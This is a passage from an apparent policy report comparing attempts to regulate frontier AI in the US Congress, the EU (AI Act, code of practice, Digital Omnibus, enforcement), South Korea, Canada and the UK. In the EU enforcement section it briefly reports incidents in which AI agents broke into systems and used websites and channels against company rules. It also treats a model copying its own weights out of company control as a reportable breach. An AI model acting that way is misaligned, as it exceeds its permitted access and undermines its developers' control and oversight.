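The FRONTIER Act's tiers offer an answer to Sacks. If Congress lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 but kept the tests for revenue and spending, a small developer above the line would owe incident reports and a short report with each new model, but would not need a framework, an auditor or an assessor. The law could then reach more models while putting most of the cost on about five companies. Sacks could reply that later regulators would extend the heavier duties, although the act's one-way power over thresholds was designed to prevent this.

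### Committee rivalry and must-pass bills

A bill's supporters also have to deal with the committees that control its subject, whose chairs decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. The chairs' influence depends on keeping subjects within their jurisdiction, and several can claim AI because it touches commerce, science, intelligence, the courts and defense. The FRONTIER Act needs the attention of two House committees from the start. Obernolte and Trahan sit on one of them, Energy and Commerce.

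Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January 2027, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. Schumer has not given his view. A special committee could settle the disputes between rival bills in one place, but it could only hold hearings and make recommendations unless Congress let it send bills to the floor.

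Democrats have many rival bills to reconcile. Lieu has a cross-party kill switch bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut a system down. Josh Gottheimer, another co-chair of the Democrats' AI commission, has a bill with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on standards for AI agents. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. It would restrict training more than any other bill and has by far the least Republican support.

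Sponsors can avoid some of these obstacles by attaching their text to a bill that Congress cannot easily let fail, such as the yearly defense authorisation. A president is unlikely to veto such a bill over one clause, and party leaders will find the 60 Senate votes it needs. But a handful of negotiators decide what stays in, often in private, and they have little reason to risk the whole bill for a disputed clause. Contested AI measures therefore tend to drop out, as happened in 2024 and with the attempted ban on state AI laws.

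At the start of December 2026, the main AI text under discussion for the fiscal year 2027 defense bill was about chip exports. Lau and colleagues list provisions from four bills, one of which would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. None of the four bills would require an American developer to test, secure or report on a training run. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions, but negotiators had not yet published a final text.

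The FRONTIER Act is not among them. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, so H.R. 9925 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it. If it lapses, its sponsors will have to introduce a new version.

### The votes in January 2027

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Three House races were undecided when Lau and colleagues gave those figures on 1 December. The party can therefore pass a bill in the House alone, with 41 votes to spare over the 218 it needs. The other thresholds are harder:

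| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |

These figures assume that every member votes and no Democrat defects. In the theory of pivotal politics, a bill the president will sign depends on the vote of the fourth most willing Republican senator, and a bill he will veto depends on the eleventh. Overriding a veto would take a quarter of Senate Republicans but only about a sixth of House Republicans, so it would be harder in the Senate.

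Four Republicans whose terms run past January have put their names to an AI measure: Kennedy, Hawley, Cruz and Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who sponsors a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. But Cruz led the effort to stop states from regulating AI, and Hawley helped defeat it. A bill that strongly preempted state law could gain Cruz and lose Hawley, as well as many Democrats, while one that set a federal minimum and let states go further could do the reverse. A bill on whistleblowers or shutdown switches with no preemption clause might win four Republican votes more easily because it avoids that dispute, though it would give the companies less reason to support it.

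Democrats could avoid the filibuster with a budget bill, as Republicans tried to do in 2025, but the president would still have to sign it, and the Byrd Rule would exclude most direct duties on developers. The bill could attach conditions to federal money, but that money matters less to frontier companies than to states.

After the election, Democratic chairs will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes in both chambers, so Republican leaders can no longer prevent a House vote as they could with the FRONTIER Act. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who led the opposition to the moratorium as the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as its chair. She has proposed mandatory reports on AI incidents, including unsafe uses of AI to improve AI. But the 44 Senate Republicans can still block any bill unless at least four of them support it, and President Trump can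 veto a bill that passes.

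## How the European Union enacted rules and then struggled to apply them

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote, must then agree on one text. There is no filibuster, and no president can veto the bill. A regulation passed this way binds companies in every member state directly, without ratification by national parliaments. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations when the EU chose binding rules. The resulting AI Act of 2024 was the first statute to base duties on a model's training compute.

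### The late addition of general-purpose models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by use, banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model fits badly into that scheme because its developer doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or rank job candidates.

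In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council agreed on a position that covered general-purpose AI but left the duties to a later act. In June 2023, the Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that went much further. It would have required every developer of a "foundation model", the term then in use, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout development and register the model in an EU database.

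Negotiators from the three institutions were close to agreeing on a tiered scheme when, on 10 November 2023, French, German and Italian officials said their governments would accept no binding rules on foundation models. Parliament's negotiators ended the meeting early. The three governments then circulated a paper arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the technology. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha were young companies that hoped to compete with American ones, and a former French digital minister was advising Mistral.

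The three governments had no formal veto. The Council passes most laws by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. In millions of people in 2023, the three accounted for

(84.4 + 68.1 + 59.0) ÷ 448.4 ≈ 0.47

of the population, well above the 35% that can deny the others a majority. But the EU treaties also require at least four states in a blocking minority. Any fourth state would do, even Malta with its half a million people, so the other negotiators had to treat the three as a veto player in Tsebelis's sense. The Parliament was also short of time, because it faced elections in June 2024 and could not count on its successor to want the same law.

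The last negotiating session ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. The Parliament kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, with fines attached. The governments got light duties for ordinary models, mostly documentation, and heavier ones only for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. They also got codes of practice, which are similar to the codes of conduct in their paper but backed by statute. Developers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

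In late 2023 hardly any model crossed the threshold. Epoch AI puts the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold.

France kept asking for changes until the end of January, but the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. The Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Between those two votes, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the Parliament complained that they had made concessions to help a European champion. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it.

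This only partly fits the prediction that strict duties drop out before a bill passes. The governments whose votes the sponsors most needed objected and got a weaker text. But the general duty to assess and reduce risk survived for the strongest models, probably because the negotiators postponed the argument over what it meant in practice.

### What the Act requires during training

The duties on general-purpose models are in the Act's fifth chapter.

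| Article | Duty | Where it touches training |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | None on the developer; it defines systemic risk | Presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
| 52 | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will | Notice can fall due before training ends |
| 53 | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | Documentation covers the training method, data, compute and energy use |
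| 54 | Appoint a representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | None directly |
| 55 (systemic risk only) | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware | Risks that arise in development count, and so does theft of the weights |

Articles 53 and 54 apply to every general-purpose model, subject to the exception for open ones. The 90-day training run from the first section would end at about three times the compute threshold. Its developer would know this before the run began, so it would have to notify the Commission without waiting for the finished model. A developer may argue, with its notice, that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

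The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law. Article 51, which the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, directs the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. An amendment takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let an official raise its threshold but never lower it. The American state laws start at 10^26 operations, so the AI Act covers some models that they do not.

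However, the duties depend on a model being placed on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before then. The EU therefore regulates training as a condition of sale. A California company that sells in Europe has to show that it assessed its model's risks, including those that arose in development, and it will struggle to do so if nobody examined them during training. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its large pretraining run.

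A company that uses a frontier model only internally may still have duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into its own product or service. It exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but only for models without systemic risk. A frontier model that a company uses in its own business may therefore be covered, but one still in testing probably isn't. Nobody has tested that boundary in court, and some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models.

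### The code of practice

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests are sufficient or how much security is enough. The code of practice is meant to fill that gap. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, began the drafting process in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote three drafts between November and March and took comments on each. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and campaign groups objected that this gave industry privileged access.

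The Act had set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the code, but the chairs delivered the final version on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began to apply. The Commission and the member states endorsed it as adequate at the start of August.

The code has a chapter on transparency, one on copyright, and one on safety and security, which only developers of models with systemic risk need. Signatories to the safety chapter agree to:

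- write a framework that defines levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and explains what the company will do at each;
- run lighter tests at set points during development, for example after a certain amount of compute, and full evaluations before release;
- decide whether the risks are acceptable before going on with the "development", release or use of the model;
- protect the weights against outside criminals and disloyal staff, among others;
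- bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions;
- send the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why the company considers it safe enough to release.

The third commitment resembles the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. As in Seoul, each company sets its own limits, but it must now justify them in a report to a regulator, which can ask questions and, since August 2026, impose fines.

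For some kinds of event, signatories must report sooner than any of the three American state laws requires. They have two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control. California's SB 53 normally allows 15 days.

Signing the code makes compliance easier to prove. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that it may count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. It also said that during the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet met every commitment.

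Signing the code does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that comes with harmonised standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The Commission has presented the code as comparable to such standards, but by October 2026 it had not asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, so no successor to the code was in preparation.

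By 1 August 2025 the Commission listed 26 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The list included no Chinese developer.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measure an agreement's depth by how far it moves parties from what they would have done without it. Most of the companies that signed the code had already published safety frameworks, so its depth lies more in the requirements to report to the regulator and use outside evaluators than in the framework. Meta refused to sign but has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as its competitors, whereas a company that refused the White House pledges of 2023 had no duty.

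| | AI Act, duties on models | Code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | Parliament and Council, 2024 | Independent chairs, then the companies that signed, 2025 |
| Duty on training | Assess and reduce risks, including those from development; secure the model | Tests at set points in development; a decision on whether to continue |
| Trigger | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | The same |
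| Who could block it | A majority in Parliament; four states with over 35% of the population | Any company, for itself; the Commission, by finding it inadequate |
| Further rules needed | Code, guidelines, rules on procedure | None, but it has force only through the Act |
| Who enforces it | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, through the Act |

### Standards, authorities and the Digital Omnibus

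The rest of the Act ran into trouble. Its rules for high-risk systems depended on two sets of preparations, and both were late.

Manufacturers needed technical standards that turn broad requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into something engineers can test. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write these by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission extended it to August 2025, which they also missed. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

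Second, each member state had to name the authorities that would supervise companies and approve the private bodies that certify products. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline.

European companies had asked for a delay before officials admitted either problem. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the high-risk rules but left the duties on models in place.

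The Omnibus was one of ten packages the Commission has put forward since February 2025 to simplify EU law, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). It had a firm deadline because the high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026 unless the Parliament and the Council both agreed to a delay before then. The Parliament adopted its position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that members wrote in fixed dates for predictability. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once standards were ready, with fixed dates only as a backstop.

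The two sides reached a deal early on 7 May. Besides the delay, it allows limits on the Act's requirements where product safety laws already contain equivalent rules (De Smedt, *Digital Omnibus On AI*, 2026). The Parliament's committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026).

The full Parliament passed the changes to the AI Act on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Only 65% of those taking part voted in favour, compared with 85% for the original Act in 2024. Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* describes opposing reasons for the abstentions. Groups on the right and the liberal Renew group thought the changes did too little to lighten the rules. The Greens and the Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening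 the Act at all, although they welcomed a new ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. Negotiators had put that ban in the same package as the delay in response to public anger over xAI's Grok. Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026) adds that French members of the Socialist and Renew groups largely abstained.

The Council gave its approval on 29 June. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The new dates are:

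| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The preamble blames the delay on late standards and late national authorities, which the legislators say made compliance more burdensome than expected.

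The 2024 text let the Commission approve a code of practice by formal act and give it "general validity" across the EU, which might have extended the code to companies that had not signed. In a small amendment, the Omnibus removed that power, and its preamble describes the codes as having "limited legal effect". The Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate, but regulators can no longer make this code, as it stands, binding on Meta.

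The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. It is now the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which probably includes the leading chatbots. For these systems it can inspect offices in the EU, make a company's promises legally binding, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of disobedience. Take a company with yearly turnover of €10 billion, or about €27.4 million a day:

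0.05 × €27.4 million ≈ €1.4 million a day

The chapter on models contains no daily penalty and no right to enter premises. Developers do most frontier training in the United States, where EU inspectors could not go anyway. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but specifies no amount and leaves the funding to the ordinary budget.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over model developers on 2 August 2026, the date in the 2024 text. It can use them in stages. *Article 91* lets it ask a developer for documents and information. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, with access through the developer's interfaces or to the source code. If necessary, it can then use *Article 93* to request safety measures, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model, and it can fine a company that ignores a request. Article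 93 covers compliance, mitigation and the market, but it includes no explicit power to halt a training run, which the FRONTIER Act would give the US commerce secretary.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The office also opened channels for complaints. The public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), but insiders can report violations of those duties anonymously, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer. Insider reports matter most for training, as they do under California's law.

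The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it sent out requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets:

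1. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models.
2. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

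The second set shows how unevenly companies had complied. The duty to publish a summary is one of the easiest in the Act to check and had applied to new models for a year, yet more than 30 companies had apparently still not met it. Some of them may have sold only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027.

The break-ins by models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been public for weeks when the requests went out. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Regnier, the spokesman who had ruled out a pause the year before, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall in connection with specific incidents.

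etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent formal requests to several companies after these incidents. They may be the same as the August requests on safety. The Commission's concerns included OpenAI models that had used websites and communication channels against the company's internal rules. It is also building secure test environments of its own, so that it will not have to rely on what developers tell it.

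Regnier would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. The duties depend on a model being on the European market, so a company could argue that an unreleased model under test falls outside the Act. The Commission has not had to answer that argument in public, but it could say that the same company sells other models with systemic risk, and that a lapse in testing one model is evidence of how the company secures the rest.

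As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers. That is unsurprising after only four months. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened with earlier EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity. The Commission does fine large American companies once it has finished an investigation, and in July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

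### Whether the law is fragile

Skeptics of the AI Act can point out that the European Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025 and then proposed one in November. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. In Raposo's view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay left those demands mostly unchanged. If so, the companies that asked for this delay will ask for another in 2027, with this one as a precedent.

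Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) argues that calling the Omnibus a postponement is incomplete, because much of the Act already applies. It also advises companies not to plan on another extension, since the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards. That is sound advice for a compliance department, but it is weak evidence that lawmakers will not extend the deadlines again, because the old dates were fixed too.

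The EU has done better at applying its rules for frontier developers. The duties and fines took effect as scheduled in the 2024 text, although the companies' letter of July 2025 had asked for a pause in these duties too. Unlike the high-risk rules, these rules did not depend on 27 governments, because the Commission supervises the models itself. The code of practice was also ready, if barely, and took the place of the missing standards. Politics probably helped. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the heaviest model duties fall on a few companies, most of them American. Few European governments would put much effort into protecting those companies, though France did so for Mistral in 2023.

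The order of the votes also favoured the law. Once a statute sets a date for a duty, the duty takes effect unless opponents win a majority to stop it, whereas a bill in Congress dies if members do nothing. Opponents of the high-risk rules won that majority in a little over eight months, because even many supporters of the Act agreed that companies could not comply without standards. That argument was harder to make about the model duties after Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed a code that explained how to meet them.

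Despite these points, the duties on frontier models may not be secure. They have been easy for the EU to defend, because no company could be fined for ignoring them until August 2026 and the Commission has so far only asked questions. An order to withdraw a leading American model would be much harder to defend, because European businesses that depend on the model would be among the first to object.

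## How South Korea passed a law while Canada and the United Kingdom did not

South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom all set out to regulate powerful AI by statute, but by December 2026 only South Korea had done so. Passing a law should be easier for a single country, especially one where the same party controls the government and the main chamber, than for the EU, which had to win over an elected parliament and enough of 27 governments.

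Canada and the United Kingdom have parliamentary systems, in which the government needs the support of the lower house and the upper house rarely stops its bills. South Korea has a single chamber, the National Assembly, and a separately elected president who can veto bills. The Assembly can override a veto with the votes of two thirds of the members present.

### South Korea merges nineteen bills

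South Korea's first attempt to pass an AI law failed. In February 2023 an Assembly subcommittee merged seven AI bills into one. Civil society groups objected to its principle of allowing new AI products first and regulating them later, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

Members of the new Assembly introduced nineteen AI bills within months. An Assembly committee can set aside competing bills and report a single alternative in its own name, so no party has to vote for its rival's text. The science committee did this on 26 November 2024. The merged bill placed a few duties on companies and offered the industry a good deal of support, including help with data, data centres and research.

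A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, and the next day it impeached the acting president too.

The acting president could still block bills during the crisis, and had vetoed six opposition bills the week before. The AI bill was safe from a veto because both main parties had helped to write it and the government wanted it. The parties had also agreed on the text before martial law, so the crisis could have delayed a vote but gave nobody a reason to renegotiate.

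### What the Korean decree decided

The Act contains little on frontier models. According to IAPP, developers of systems whose training compute exceeds a certain threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Act left the threshold to an enforcement decree, which the government can issue without another vote.

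The Ministry of Science and ICT issued a draft decree in September 2025. The final version took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The ministry had its rules ready about thirteen months after the vote, whereas the standards for the EU's high-risk rules were unfinished on those rules' original start date.

The threshold is 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), the same as in the American state laws and ten times the EU's. Developers of models above it may have to adopt a risk management plan and measures to protect users, and report to the ministry on both. The rules also apply to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, as Baker Botts notes, so training models in California does not exempt a company. In September 2025 the ministry said that large foreign companies such as OpenAI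 and Google would have to appoint a local representative (Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*).

ZwillGen, another law firm, points out that a model must meet every one of several criteria, including compute and the use of state-of-the-art technology, to fall under the Korean rules. The ministry's safety notice adds a test of how much risk the system poses.

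When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The compute threshold alone does not easily explain this, because Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. Either the other criteria excluded Grok 4 or the ministry did not accept outside estimates, which is possible because most developers do not publish their compute.

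The EU's duties on frontier AI had applied since August 2025 and California's since the start of January, so the Korean duties were not the world first that officials called them.

Even a covered company would have faced little risk of punishment. For at least the first year, the ministry will not investigate or punish anyone, and it may extend this period depending on how international standards and the market develop. After that, the ministry will order a company to correct a violation and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300, which a company with $500 million in yearly revenue earns in about 21 minutes. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is roughly 50 times higher.

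*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank wary of most technology regulation, praised the Act's support for industry but called its compute threshold blunt and its reporting duties heavy on process. The complaint about reporting may matter later, but the duties currently cover no model, and ITIF was writing before the ministry had settled the details.

The Assembly has since amended the law. Changes that took effect on 21 July 2026 require public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and provide help for people who struggle to use AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Korean companies were still concerned about how the government decides which uses count as "high-impact". Those rules apply to uses in areas such as energy and finance, regardless of how a developer trained the model.

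### Canada puts AI inside a privacy bill

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. AIDA was part of Bill C-27, which also contained an act to rewrite the law on how companies handle personal information and another to create a tribunal for related disputes. Including AI in a privacy bill surprised many people, according to Mondaq, and the government had not consulted industry or civil society in any significant way beforehand.

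AIDA would have required anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system, including its developer, to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias. Fines for breaking these duties could have reached C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, with larger fines for serious offences. But the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, along with most of what an adequate assessment would involve.

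Critics said Canada's Parliament was being asked to approve a law without knowing whom it would bind. In its 2023 explanatory paper, the government expected the regulations to take about two years after the bill passed. Critics also objected that the minister responsible for promoting the industry would enforce the law, helped by a commissioner from the same department.

The Canadian government tried to fill gaps in the bill in late 2023 with amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose models. The amendments filled some of the gaps, but they also meant that the committee was studying a bill its sponsor wanted to rewrite.

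The governing Liberals had no majority in the House of Commons, so they needed another party's support at each stage. In 2024 the industry committee began reviewing Bill C-27 clause by clause. The privacy acts came before AIDA in the text, and opposition members disliked the proposed tribunal. From late September a dispute over government documents unrelated to AI also took up most of the Commons' time, so the bill could hardly have moved forward even if the committee had finished.

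On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request, which ended the session and cancelled every pending bill. To revive a bill, a government must reintroduce it and take it through three readings in each chamber, according to the law firm Blakes. Parliament was due back on 24 March, but on 23 March the new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election for 28 April.

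Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was never voted down, but it lapsed after two and a half years. South Korea's second attempt at an AI law passed about seven months after the National Assembly's term began.

Canada's remaining AI rules mostly govern the state's own use of AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* points to Ontario's Bill 194, which covers AI in public bodies, and to the federal Treasury Board's rules for government departments. Companies can also sign the government's 2023 voluntary code on generative AI. None of these places a legal duty on companies that train frontier models. Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that AIDA would not return in the same form.

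### Britain's bill that never appeared

Before the British election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot stop them, and by convention it does not vote down bills that carry out promises in the governing party's manifesto. The government was therefore close to being the only veto player.

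The King's Speech that month, which lists a government's planned laws, repeated the promise in weaker form. Ministers would "seek" legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece from spring 2026, a draft bill supposedly due at the end of 2024 did not appear, and neither did a consultation expected after autumn 2025. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill. It instead proposed "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under relaxed rules, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

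That summer's break-ins by AI agents increased the pressure on the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was also Labour. Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help.

At the Labour Party's 2026 conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

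John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS quoted by Breese, said Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit by the owner. Narayan's argument also leaves out models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. Getty Images had to drop its claim that Stability AI broke British copyright law by training on Getty's pictures, because there was no evidence that the training took place in the country. Even if copyright law works as a ban on training, companies can avoid it by training elsewhere.

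On 12 October the UK government shifted its position slightly. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government could not rely only on companies to assess their own risks, and that it was considering AI additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, such as reports of near misses. The bill, already in the House of Lords, updates security rules for services such as hospitals, power and water. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, responded that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

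A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers broad powers. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith also complains that Parliament had about one day to examine the clause. This is an opinion piece by a critic, and the clause's reach depends on secondary legislation, which the government said would follow after consultation with industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Ministers make secondary legislation under powers in an act, usually with much less scrutiny than a bill receives. Critics of AIDA in Canada had also objected to its reliance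 on secondary legislation.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has eleven MPs from three parties, including seven from Labour, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report states that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It lists ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory right of access to models, weak controls on training and internal use, and the absence of any power to stop a deployment. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has access to them only because companies agree.

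Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI systems came closer to building their successors. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his response: an international compact during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, a new Cabinet committee, and passage of the cyber bill. It does not mention a frontier AI bill, and its description of the cyber bill lists essential services, data centres and IT providers but not AI developers. The cyber bill was not yet law. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

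| | South Korea: AI Basic Act | Canada: AIDA | United Kingdom: promised frontier bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | Both main parties, 260 votes to 1 | The cabinet only | The governing party, in its manifesto |
| Duty on training | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Assess and reduce risks of high-impact systems | None published |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations, plus other criteria | "High-impact", left to regulations | "Most powerful" models, never defined |
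| Who could block it | Assembly majority; president, subject to override | Opposition parties together; end of the session | In practice, the government itself |
| Further rules needed | Enforcement decree, in force January 2026 | Regulations, about two years after passage | A bill |
| Who enforces it | Science ministry, after a grace period | Innovation minister | Nobody |

### What separates the three

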